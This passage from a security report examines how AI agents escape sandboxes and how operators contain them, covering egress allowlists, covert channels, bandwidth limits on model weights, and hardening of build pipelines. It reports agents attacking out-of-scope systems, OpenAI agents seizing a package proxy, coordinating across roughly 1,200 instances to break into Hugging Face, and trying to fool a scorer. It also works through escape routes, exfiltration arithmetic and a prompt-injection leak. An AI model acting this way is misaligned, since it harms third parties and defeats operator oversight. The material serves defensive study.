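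Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first disclosure, concedes that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. One wrong setting was enough to open the boundary because the prompts didn't limit where the model could look, nobody had a process for checking that the environment was sealed, and no monitor could intervene during a run.

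Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and states that it follows them itself:

- By default, the sandbox has no internet access. The one permitted outside connection goes to the model's API, and the keys for it stay outside the environment. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing its configuration and then by trying to escape. People supervise closely, there is no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. The model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out.
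- The tester confirms that the task is solvable, because agents with a dead target often look for another way. (In two of the incidents, the model went onto the internet after failing to reach its intended target.)
- Every prompt states which targets, actions and network boundaries are in scope, and a monitor with the same information watches the run.

Anthropic's practices also call for wording the scope as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, whereas a false statement about the environment gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

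Some evidence suggests that such instructions help. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that using the system prompt and surrounding software of its Codex product could reduce the rate at which models compromised out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the rate under its sparser research prompts. Those experiments changed the prompt and the software together, so they don't show how much the wording contributed. Mythos 5 was less responsive in Anthropic's replays. It kept attacking as the evidence of a real target grew, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

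The escape test is also limited, mainly by the number of attempts. If a model escapes in one run in a thousand, twenty test runs would reveal this about 2% of the time, while an evaluation of 5,000 runs would almost certainly include an escape. Anthropic recommends testing at length for roughly this reason. A newer model may also find a route that an older one missed.

Even a thorough test shows only the state of the boundary on that day, so some risk remains between tests. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes, each harmless by itself, can combine to open a gap over days or weeks, and recommends that operators keep running automated attempts to break their own boundaries.

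Some work needs internet access. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it access. Checking that the test environment was cut off from the internet would not have prevented those actions. For such tests, Anthropic offers only to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

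### A permitted service with its own way out

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but they still reached the internet. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Agents in the sandbox sometimes need to install packages, so OpenAI let them connect to a package proxy on its internal network that could fetch the packages they requested from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents took over the proxy and used its internet access.

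According to the timeline in the company's technical report, agents first reached the internet through the proxy on 26 May, during training. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent making connections it shouldn't have been able to make. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In early July the agents' activity caused the proxy to fail, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the proxy offline and had a rebuilt version running by 6 July with the known weaknesses blocked, but agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

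Over 11–13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, running code on 41 servers and downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its own systems on 19 July, and the company linked this to the break-in the next day.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package proxy, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had invited the investigators, two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work on its premises for six days.

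Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Many of the agents were given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to get a passing score by fooling the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside the scope of their task.

METR's counts are probably somewhat imprecise, because its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied all the data, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. Still, METR and OpenAI both report that the agents communicated and got out through a service they had permission to use, which is the finding that matters for containment.

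### Relays and stores

The agents had to break into the package proxy to make it relay their traffic. METR found that they could leave messages for one another with only the minimal permissions for installing packages, because the service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity apart. This was a storage channel in Lampson's sense, and fixing the flaws that allowed the takeover would not have closed it.

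OpenAI reports that the agents also kept stolen credentials and other material in a user's account on another company's storage platform, used a customer's application on the cloud provider Modal as a relay, and copied private data into public datasets on Hugging Face itself. These are ordinary services, and a company that does machine learning might well have Hugging Face on its allowlist.

An allowlist therefore controls only the first connection. If the agent can make a permitted service act on its behalf, it can reach whatever that service can reach. It can also send data to anyone who can read what it writes to the service.

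In the policy for Acme, the company in the running example, even the entry that looks safest of the three could give the agent access to the whole internet. That entry, `packages.acme.internal`, allows only reading from an internal server, but if the server can connect to any site, a break-in there gives the agent the same access. The `github.com` entry also allows indirect access to other networks, since a pull request can start a build on a runner with its own network access. GitHub hosts strangers' accounts too, so a rule that named only the host would allow pushes to a thief's repository. Acme's policy uses path rules to limit pushes to its own repository.

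One remedy is to allow fewer, narrower destinations. For each allowed service, Acme would check what the service can reach and who else can read what the agent leaves there, and would remove any service the job doesn't need. OpenAI removed the package proxy from the affected research environment. It also reports that technical controls now block high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through other services, except for a cached service that some workflows need. Such limits reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, because any service that is still allowed could have an unknown flaw.

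The services that remain need hardening and their own egress limits. Acme could put its package proxy behind a firewall that allows outbound connections only to the registries the proxy copies from. The firewall has to be separate from the proxy so that whoever takes over the proxy can't change the rules. OpenAI's plan includes independent firewalls and measures to stop a compromised service from altering its own network boundary. Such limits would have made it much harder for an agent that took over the package proxy to reach Hugging Face.

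The package registries themselves remain a way through the boundary. Anyone can publish on PyPI, as Mythos 5 did, so a compromised proxy that can connect to it might be able to send data there or harm people who install packages from it. Acme could remove the live connection by loading packages onto the proxy in advance from a separate machine, but developers would then have to wait for any package the proxy lacks.

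Each run should also have its own short-lived credential, so that the proxy can keep the runs' data apart and the operator can see what each run did and cut off one without stopping the others. Many of OpenAI's workloads shared one credential for the package proxy, and the company removed that credential from new workloads after the outage. The agents were back online within about two days of the removal. Separate credentials won't stop an agent that exploits a flaw in the proxy or uses other people's credentials. The agents attacked Hugging Face with the help of 14 user credentials that they found exposed in a public dataset.

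OpenAI is also adding a second layer of network isolation, with one set of controls at the sandbox and another across the whole cluster. Traffic that both layers allow can still get through. In July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then went through the package proxy. A second layer that also allowed traffic to the proxy would not have stopped it.

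All of these measures come from OpenAI's own account of its plans, and METR's investigation did not cover them. They are sensible responses to what went wrong, but there is no independent evidence yet of how well they work.

### Secrets inside permitted requests

Suppose now that the boundary has no gaps and that no approved service will relay or store anything for a thief. The agent still chooses part of each request, such as a search term, a file name or the text of a pull request. If somebody outside can read that part, it can carry a secret. How much can leave depends on the channel's capacity, which for this purpose is

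$$C = b \times r$$

where $b$ is the number of bytes the agent can choose in each request and $r$ is the number of requests per hour. (Information theory has a more general definition that allows for noise. This product is the ceiling for a channel where every byte arrives intact.)

At 200 bytes a request and 600 requests an hour, 120 kilobytes can leave every hour. The table applies this rate to data of different sizes.

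| Data | Size | Requests needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password | 16 bytes | 1 | Immediate |
| Fifty customer records | 10 kilobytes | 50 | 5 minutes |
| A compressed code repository | 10 megabytes | 50,000 | 3.5 days |
| The weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 5 billion | About 950 years |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. One terabyte would hold about 500 billion weights at two bytes each.

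A tighter limit does little to delay the leak of the small secrets at the top of the table. If Acme cut the capacity a hundredfold, to 2 bytes a request, sending out the repository would take nearly a year, but sending out the password would still take less than a minute. Some capacity would remain even if Acme removed free text altogether. If an agent can request any of 1,024 packages, each choice conveys ten bits to anyone who can see it.

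Volume limits therefore protect large files far better than small secrets, and they suit model weights particularly well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. Few security controls offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, though this one applies only if the limit itself holds and the thief cannot carry out a disk.

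### Bandwidth limits for model weights

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put egress bandwidth controls on the secure environments that hold its model weights. The controls limit the rate of outbound traffic, and when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying weights, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic aims to set the limits low enough that a thief who had otherwise compromised its systems would still find it very hard to get the weights out before somebody noticed. It also found that setting the limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

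The accompanying Anthropic report calls the controls preliminary and experimental, and says weights may eventually need to be kept on networks with no outside connection. The company's description doesn't include a rate, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for its models. By August 2026, Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version for defence against the most capable states. The draft standard keeps weights in enclaves inside a network with no external connections. It also physically limits the bandwidth out of each enclave, a limit meant to hold even if every other measure fails. Staff would have to move anything too large for that limit on encrypted physical media. According to the draft, this might make it infeasible to train a model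 across several sites, a serious drawback for a company that trains that way.

The 950-year figure also applies only if the thief sends the weights at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of performance, which would reduce the time to between 59 and 10 years. The 16-fold result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence for higher factors on large models is more indirect, since it rests partly on how closely the compressed weights match the originals.

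The figure also assumes a single agent. If 1,200 agents (the number on OpenAI's message board) each had an allowance of 120 kilobytes an hour and sent different parts of the same file, the terabyte would take about nine and a half months. With 16-fold compression, it would take 18 days. An operator who sets a limit per agent raises the total limit by running more agents, perhaps without meaning to.

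A limit doesn't need to make theft take centuries, because a slow theft gives the operator more time to notice. Brown and colleagues model the chance of getting the weights out undetected as

$$(1-p)^T$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection on any one day and $T$ is the number of days the theft takes. If $p$ is 1%, a thief who needs a month succeeds about 74% of the time, and one who needs a year succeeds less than 3% of the time. In reality the daily chance wouldn't be constant, and a thief who sends less per day may also be harder to spot. But the model shows why a moderate limit is worth much more with monitoring than without it.

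The limit on outbound data has to leave room for legitimate traffic. A service that sends a million users ten pages of text each a day sends out roughly 30 gigabytes daily, or a terabyte in just over a month. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the text before it leaves. Text compresses much better than model weights do, so the operator could set a stricter limit without cutting users off. For the most capable models, the paper proposes having a weaker model write the full text for the user. The more capable model would only answer the weaker model's questions, within a strict limit on bits.

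### Data budgets and what they leave open

Acme can apply the same idea to its coding agent with a data budget, which caps the number of bytes sent to each destination during a task. Fixing the date bug might require sending 20 kilobytes to GitHub, so a 50-kilobyte budget would allow an ordinary fix but block a copy of the whole repository. An agent with a good reason to send more would have to wait for a developer's approval. The egress proxy should count the total across all agents and tasks with access to the same data, for the reason shown in the example of the 1,200 agents.

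The connection to the model provider needs to be handled separately because each request can carry hundreds of kilobytes of context, and a single budget for all traffic would have to be too large to be useful. Acme has already decided to trust the provider with this context, and a budget wouldn't help if it hadn't.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining volume limits with fixed formats, and letting a message leave an inference server only in reply to an incoming request. Both measures reduce how much the agent can choose freely. They work less well for a coding agent, because its main output is text that nobody can specify in advance. Acme can test its budget as it would test the seal, by trying to send more dummy data than the budget allows.

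Acme's volume limit would still let an agent send the fifty customer records five times over, or a password or access token thousands of times. An attack on another system may also take very little traffic. Injecting credentials at the egress proxy, as Acme does, protects them better than a volume limit. Customer records should be kept away from the agent where possible. For example, an agent that needs only realistic dates to reproduce a bug should get invented records. If the job requires the real records, any request that an outsider can observe might disclose something about them, and a volume limit can only reduce how much.

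## Restricting and watching build pipelines

Acme's egress policy applies to the sandbox where its agent works. When the agent opens a pull request for the date bug, a build starts on a runner, which the policy does not cover. GitHub-hosted runners can connect to anything on the internet by default, as GitHub (2026) acknowledges in a security roadmap for GitHub Actions, its build service.

Open network access is especially dangerous on a runner. The runner installs packages and executes their scripts, so much of the code it runs comes from strangers. The same machine often holds the credentials for publishing the finished software, which other people then install. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from people who install a package, and attackers use those tokens to put the malware into more packages.

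### What an agent changes

An agent that adds a dependency decides what code the runner will execute. It may take the package name from its training data or from the text of an issue, and it may have no information about who maintains the package. The runner then installs the package in the same environment as any credentials the build has.

An agent can also edit the pipeline itself, because on GitHub the workflow files that define it are in the repository with the rest of the code. For an ordinary pull request, GitHub uses the workflow file from the proposed change, so the agent's edit can take effect before anyone reviews it. GitHub withholds secrets from builds for pull requests from an outsider's copy of the repository. But Acme's agent pushes its branches directly to `acme/app`, so its builds can receive the repository's secrets.

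Acme can give the agent a token that lacks permission to change workflow files, and GitHub will then reject any push that changes them. The agent could still change another file that the workflow uses, such as a script or the test configuration, so Acme should keep its publishing credentials out of every build that starts before a person has reviewed the change.

Some agents run inside the pipeline. With GitHub Agentic Workflows, maintainers describe a job in plain English and a coding agent carries it out on a runner. Uses include sorting issues, analysing failed builds and writing tests (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the documentation for its agent firewall, warns of indirect prompt injection, which is a risk here too because these agents read text from outsiders on a machine that can run commands.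 An attacker may now be able to attack the pipeline by writing a comment that the agent follows, without submitting any malicious code.

### The five phases of a build

A build needs different access at different times. The table shows what would be enough for Acme's application.

| Phase | What the runner does | Connections it needs | Credentials it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Downloads the source code, dependencies and build tools | Code host and package proxy | Read-only tokens for both |
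| Compile | Turns the source into runnable code | None | None |
| Test | Runs the new code | None, or a test database on the same machine | Throwaway test passwords |
| Package | Bundles the result into a file and records the file's hash | None | None |
| Publish | Signs and uploads the file | One registry and a signing service | Permission to publish that one package |

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. In every phase the runner also sends its log and results to the build service. This connection matters in the tj-actions case below.

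Compiling and testing execute the most outside code and need almost no access. Publishing needs the most valuable credential, but it only copies a finished file and doesn't need to run any of the project's code. Many pipelines run all the phases in one job, so a test script can read the publishing token.

Acme can put the phases in separate jobs on fresh machines. The publishing job receives the finished file, checks its hash and uploads it without unpacking it. The test job may be harder to isolate, because some tests call outside services. Acme can replay recorded responses for most of these tests and run the rest in a separate job with a short allowlist.

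The build service also has to limit each secret to the jobs that need it. GitLab (2026), a rival code host, made a secrets manager generally available in October that does this and logs every read. GitHub plans something similar, and also plans to stop letting everyone who can change a repository's code manage its secrets.

### Hermetic builds

A hermetic build compiles without network access, using only inputs that somebody declared beforehand. The declaration names each dependency and tool and gives its hash. For a Python project such as Acme's, the core of it is two commands:

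```sh
# Fetch job: network on, packages downloaded but not run
pip download --require-hashes --only-binary=:all: \
    -r requirements.lock -d deps/

# Build job: network off
pip install --no-index --find-links=deps/ \
    --require-hashes -r requirements.lock
```

The fetch job downloads every package in the lock file and rejects any whose hash doesn't match. The `--only-binary` option excludes packages that must run their own set-up code to install. The build job then starts in a container with no network, and `--no-index` restricts the installer to the downloaded files. To be strict, Acme would also pin the container image by its hash, since the image supplies Python and the other build tools.

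If the date package tries to contact a server during the build, the connection fails. If somebody adds a dependency without declaring it, the build also fails, so the omission is easy to notice.

Hermetic builds take work to set up, especially for projects whose build scripts download things as they run. They also don't make declared inputs safe. If Acme declares a malicious version of the date package, the build will include it, and the code will run later on customers' machines, which have network access. A shared cache can also weaken the isolation if builds of unreviewed changes can write files that a release build later reads.

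### Pinned versions, package proxies and waiting periods

Pinning means naming the exact version of each dependency instead of accepting the latest. PyPI distinguishes a true lock file, which includes hashes, from a list of names and version numbers. An installer can use the hashes to detect whether someone has replaced the file behind a version number.

Build steps should also be pinned to a fixed version. A GitHub Action is a reusable step that a workflow uses from another repository, usually by naming a tag such as `v4`. The repository's owner can move a tag to different code. A commit hash identifies one exact state of the code, so a workflow that specifies the hash keeps running the code its maintainers reviewed. However, a pinned Action may call other Actions by tag. GitHub plans to add a lock section to workflow files that would also cover these indirect dependencies.

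A package proxy lets Acme apply its rules in one place. It can keep a copy of each approved version and block everything else, so developers, agents and runners all get the same file. This works only if the proxy is well protected, and OpenAI's proxy was not.

A waiting period (also called a cooldown) delays new releases for a few days so that somebody has time to discover malware. PyPI gives three days as an example, and in `uv`, a Python package installer, the setting takes one line:

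```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

Two attacks in March 2026 suggest that waiting three days before installing a new release is usually long enough for crude malware in popular packages to be caught. PyPI quarantined malicious releases of LiteLLM after two and a half hours and those of another package, telnyx, in less than four hours. But a subtler backdoor might go unnoticed for months. Waiting also involves some free-riding, because some of the warning comes from people who installed the package immediately. If everyone waited, detection would depend on the researchers and companies that scan new releases.

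Waiting also delays security fixes. PyPI recommends combining the delay with vulnerability scanning and notes that the update bots Dependabot and Renovate skip the delay for security updates by default. Acme's agent shouldn't be able to skip the delay on its own, because an attacker could easily claim in an issue that an update fixes a vulnerability.

### Short-lived credentials and signed provenance

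An ordinary publishing token works until someone revokes it, so a thief can use it months later from any machine. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, requires no stored token. The project's owner registers a specific repository and workflow with PyPI. When that workflow runs, the code host confirms its identity and PyPI issues a token that expires within minutes. The workflow can also require a person's approval before it publishes.

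Short-lived credentials don't help if the attacker's code runs in the publishing job, where it can request a valid token or change the file just before the upload. That is another reason to run as little as possible in that job.

Provenance is a record of how somebody built a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that sets requirements for it. The record includes the finished file's hash, the source commit, the build instructions and the identity of the platform that ran the build. SLSA's build levels make the record progressively harder to forge:

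- At level 1, provenance exists, but the publisher could have written anything in it.
- At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs it.
- At level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps.

Before installing a package, Acme's proxy would compute the file's hash, compare it with the one in the provenance, check the platform's signature and confirm that the source repository is the expected one. These checks would reject a file that an attacker built on their own machine, but they would accept one that the official pipeline built from malicious source code, because its provenance would be accurate. SLSA version 1.0 also doesn't require hermetic builds, so a level 3 package's build could have downloaded undeclared code.

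Many packages still have no provenance, so a proxy that rejected them all would be impractical. A more usable rule is to block a release that lacks provenance only if earlier versions of the package had it. According to TecnoAndroid's *GitHub Package Firewall*, a new GitHub service can do this for SLSA provenance.

### Signals of abnormal build activity

Builds are more repetitive than agent activity. The same pipeline runs many times a week with roughly the same steps, so simple comparisons with earlier runs can reveal a lot. However, every useful warning sign can also have a harmless cause.

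| Signal | A legitimate change that looks the same | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| A connection to a new destination | A registry moves its downloads to a new host | Find which process and phase opened it, and whether the registry announced the move |
| An unexpected child process, such as a shell started by a test | A new dependency compiles some C code, or a test starts a database | Check what the process reads and whether a reviewed change explains it |
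| A changed workflow file | A developer adds a newer Python version to the tests | Look for new permissions, triggers, secrets or unpinned Actions |
| A dependency absent from the lock file | Someone added a package and forgot to update the lock file | Check whether the reviewed change names the package, then rebuild from an updated lock file |
| A secret read in the wrong phase | A new integration test needs a password | Compare the secret with the job's purpose; no test needs the publishing token |
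| A release with no matching source commit | A maintainer published by hand or pushed the tag late | Ask the maintainer through a separate channel, and compare the package with a fresh build from the source |

An explanation in the pull request isn't enough, because whoever made the change may also have written it. It's better to have evidence that the attacker probably doesn't control, such as an announcement from the registry or a clean rebuild.

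These signals get noisier when an agent writes the code. One legitimate new dependency can produce a new destination, new child processes and a changed lock file in the same build. The agent's task helps to separate expected changes from suspicious ones. Fixing a date bug could require a date package and a compiler that the build never used before. It doesn't require a new trigger in the workflow file or access to the publishing token, so Acme can stop the build if either appears, without any statistical analysis.

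Some signals come too late to prevent harm. By the time a log shows that a test read the publishing token, the code may already have sent it. When a rule is as clear as "tests never need this secret", enforcing it is better than watching for violations.

### How an unexpected connection exposed the tj-actions compromise

`tj-actions/changed-files` is a GitHub Action that lists the files a change has touched. Sharma (2025) reported in *Harden-Runner detection* that more than 23,000 repositories were using it in March 2025. Attackers obtained an access token belonging to the project's bot, added a malicious commit, and moved the Action's existing tags to it. Esler (2025) reported in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* that this affected all 361 tagged versions. Projects that referred to the Action by tag ran the malicious code in their next build without changing anything.

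The commit looked like routine maintenance because it was described as a lock file update and listed the update bot Renovate as its author. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the attackers had added it to a genuine Renovate pull request, which the repository then merged automatically. The commit lacked a verified signature, which was one visible oddity.

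StepSecurity, Sharma's company, sells a tool called Harden-Runner that records which destinations builds connect to and flags unusual ones. On 14 March it flagged a connection to `gist.githubusercontent.com`, where GitHub hosts text snippets. The Action was downloading a script from there, and the script searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them in the build log. StepSecurity had confirmed by 17:00 UTC that most versions of the Action were compromised. GitHub removed the Action 21 hours later.

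The connection was unusual for these builds, but the host belongs to GitHub, so an allowlist that permitted every GitHub domain, a natural choice for a GitHub build, would not have blocked it. To block it, the allowlist would have had to include only the hosts that the build normally used.

The attack exposed the secrets in the build log. A runner has to send its log to GitHub, so no egress policy can block that traffic without stopping the build. In a public repository, anyone can read the log. Sharma found no evidence that the code sent the secrets to any other remote destination. An egress block could therefore have interrupted this attack only when the Action downloaded its script. If the attackers had included the script in the Action, the build would have made no unexpected connection to trigger Harden-Runner's network alert.

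The log is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, since outsiders are supposed to receive it. GitHub masks secrets it recognises in logs, but the attackers had disguised the ones they exposed. The dependable protection is to keep secrets out of jobs that run code from outsiders. Making logs private also helps, though less than it used to, because coding agents now read build logs to work out why a test failed. A secret in a private log could end up in an agent's context and from there in a public comment.

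Pinning the Action to an earlier commit hash would have prevented the whole attack. A waiting period based on version numbers would not have prevented it, because the attackers changed which commits the old version tags pointed to.

This is the best-documented success for anomaly detection in builds, but it is only one case. Most of the detail comes from StepSecurity, which sells the detector, although Unit 42 also credits the company with the discovery. Sharma doesn't report how often the tool flags harmless destinations, which an operator would need to know before relying on it.

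### LiteLLM: a security scanner leaks the publishing credentials

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Agent software often includes it, so people may install it without knowing. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI.

The attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, an open-source security scanner used in LiteLLM's build pipeline. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces Trivy's compromise to a GitHub workflow that ran code from outsiders' pull requests with elevated privileges and access to secrets. *Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, identifies three weaknesses that together exposed the company's publishing credentials: all build steps shared one environment, the credentials were permanent and stored in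 that environment, and the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a known version.

With those credentials, the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. The malware collected passwords, login keys and cloud credentials, encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain LiteLLM doesn't own (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026).

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible. That many downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute, whereas PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets around 1,700 a minute across all versions. Over PyPI's longer period, the rate is about 780 a minute, just under half the normal rate, which fits its estimate that 40–50% of installations took the latest version automatically.

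The controls above would have had different effects at LiteLLM and at a company, such as Acme, that installs the library.

| Control | In LiteLLM's pipeline | At a company installing LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies pinned by hash | Prevents the theft, if the pin is to a clean version of Trivy | Prevents installation |
| Three-day waiting period | Uncertain; useless if the attackers altered an existing version | Prevents installation |
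| Separate jobs for scanning and publishing | Prevents the theft of publishing credentials | Reduces what the malware can steal |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Leaves no permanent token to steal | Doesn't prevent installation |
| Default-deny egress | Blocks the theft unless the data leaves through a permitted service | Blocks the connection to the fake domain, but the malware stays installed |
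| Hermetic compilation | Misses it, because the attack came through the scanning step | Stops theft during the build, but the malware may end up in the product |
| Provenance check | Doesn't prevent the theft | Detects it only if earlier releases had provenance |
| Check for a matching source commit | Detects the releases after the upload | Detects them, if the check comes before installation |

Pinning has the strongest evidence, because LiteLLM's official Docker image pinned its dependencies and LiteLLM reports that the image's users were unaffected. The other entries are inferences from how the attack worked.

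Monitoring LiteLLM's runner would have missed the malicious upload because the attackers didn't use the pipeline for it. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), an engineer's account from the day of the attack, reports that neither malicious version had a corresponding tag or release in the project's GitHub repository. Automatically comparing PyPI uploads with the repository's tags and releases could have raised an alarm within minutes. LiteLLM later made a stricter comparison, checking the contents of 20 earlier PyPI releases against the source code, and all of them matched.

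Building an allowlist from observed traffic risks approving fake domains with plausible names. A developer who saw `models.litellm.cloud` in the log of denied requests from a build that uses LiteLLM might well have approved it.

LiteLLM has since rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments, adopted Trusted Publishers, and started signing its Docker images. It also plans a waiting period for its own dependencies. Its account of the cause reflects what the company understood in late March, when it was still investigating with Google's security firm Mandiant.

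### GitHub's controls in November 2026

GitHub offers several controls on what builds and agents can fetch or contact, but they cover different parts of the pipeline.

| Control | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Egress firewall for hosted runners | All outbound traffic from the runner | Preview planned for late September to late December 2026 |
| Azure private networking | Hosted runners placed in a customer's own Azure network | Available since 2024 |
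| Agentic Workflows | Agents that run as steps in a pipeline | Generally available since 28 October 2026 |
| Copilot agent firewall | Commands that GitHub's own coding agent runs | On by default, with a recommended allowlist |
| Package firewall | npm (JavaScript) packages requested through it | Public preview since 20 October 2026 |
| Allowlist of Actions | Which Actions a workflow may use | On all plans since February 2026 |

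The egress firewall would fill the largest gap. GitHub plans to run it outside the runner's virtual machine, so that an attacker with full control of the runner couldn't change it. Administrators could restrict domains, address ranges and HTTP methods. In monitoring mode, the firewall would link every request to the job, step and command that made it, giving investigators the information they would want in a case like tj-actions. GitHub appears not to have announced a launch by mid-November.

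Until it arrives, a company that wants to restrict hosted runners can use the Azure option, which applies the company's existing firewall rules to the runners (GitHub, 2024). It can also use a third-party tool such as Harden-Runner, which has been able to block connections on GitHub's macOS and Windows runners since July, according to Kurmi (2026) of StepSecurity. Alternatively, the company can run its own runners behind its own proxy, but it would then have to clean them between builds.

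Agentic Workflows has better defaults than an ordinary workflow. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a strict mode in which the agent has no access to secrets and a firewall limits its connections. The agent proposes a comment or a pull request instead of writing to the repository directly. A separate stage limits the number of proposed writes and removes secrets from them before carrying them out. That stage would probably catch an access token in a comment, but it is less likely to catch private source code, which doesn't look like a secret.

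InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover custom jobs or cases where a maintainer gives the workflow direct write permission. Acme could therefore run an agent in a protected job next to a custom job with none of those limits.

The Copilot agent's firewall is narrower. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* states that it applies only to processes the agent starts through its shell tool, so it doesn't cover MCP servers or the set-up steps that run beforehand. Those steps typically install dependencies, and the firewall would not stop a malicious package from doing damage at that stage. GitHub adds that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

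GitHub's npm package firewall checks requests against a list of known malware and can impose a waiting period on new versions. The preview is open only to GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers (GitHub, 2026). A GitHub spokesperson told Help Net Security that the service takes release dates from the package's metadata (*GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*, 2026), so the waiting period is only as reliable as those dates.

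Runners and agents also have to be configured to use the package firewall. On a hosted runner with open network access, a script can ignore that setting and download from the public registry. To prevent this, Acme would need an egress rule that blocks the registry. Because its application uses Python packages, Acme would have to enforce the waiting period at its own package proxy anyway.

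## How abnormal tool use is defined and detected

An agent's sessions vary far more than a pipeline's builds. Acme's coding agent may read three files to fix one bug and forty to fix the next, and most such differences don't indicate a problem. To detect abnormal tool use, an operator has to define what counts as abnormal and record enough about each call to apply that definition.

### Four meanings of "abnormal"

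"Abnormal" can mean that a tool call breaks a rule, is rare for the agent, falls outside the task's scope or causes harm. A call can meet any one of these descriptions without meeting the others.

| Event | Forbidden by a rule | Rare for this agent | Outside the scope | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to read the comments on an issue, as it does in most tasks, but Acme's allowlist omits them by mistake | Yes | No | No | No |
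| A developer tells the agent to run a database migration that happens once a year | No | Yes | No | No |
| The agent fixes the date bug and, as it often does, also tidies up unrelated code | No | No | Yes | No |
| The agent emails the weekly report to the usual partner, as instructed, but the attachment contains stolen customer records | No | No | No | Yes |

The operator cares most about harm, which is also the hardest of the four to observe. Nothing in the weekly email's recipient, tool or timing shows that it carries stolen records. Detectors therefore use broken rules, rare behaviour or departures from scope as evidence of harm, and each produces its own errors. For example, a detector of rare events would flag the migration and miss the email. Harmless actions outside the scope have received little attention, and Rashidi found that none of the surveyed access-control papers addresses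 them.

Researchers also use different definitions, which makes their results hard to compare. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) calls a session abnormal if its calls come in an order not seen before or don't make sense together. That includes innocent mistakes, such as a medical agent sending a patient with a cough to a psychiatrist. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) tries to block actions that the user's request did not authorise, which is closer to a definition based on scope. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) looks for sessions in which an attacker has manipulated a tool's inputs or outputs.

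### What to record about each call

Suppose that Acme relaxes its policy and lets the agent comment on the public issue tracker. A developer asks the agent to fix the date bug in issue 42 and to reply when it has finished. The session goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the issue, which contains an attacker's hidden request for sample data.
2. It reads the date-handling code in the private repository.
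3. It reads `customers.csv`, a file of customer records in the same repository.
4. It edits the code and runs the tests.
5. It opens a pull request.
6. It comments on the public issue and includes fifty customer records.

An ordinary session would skip step 3 and end with a comment such as "Fixed in version 2.3". An investigator needs nine pieces of information to judge the comment in step 6, and no single log contains them all.

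| What to record | In step 6 | Application log | Network log | Operating-system events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
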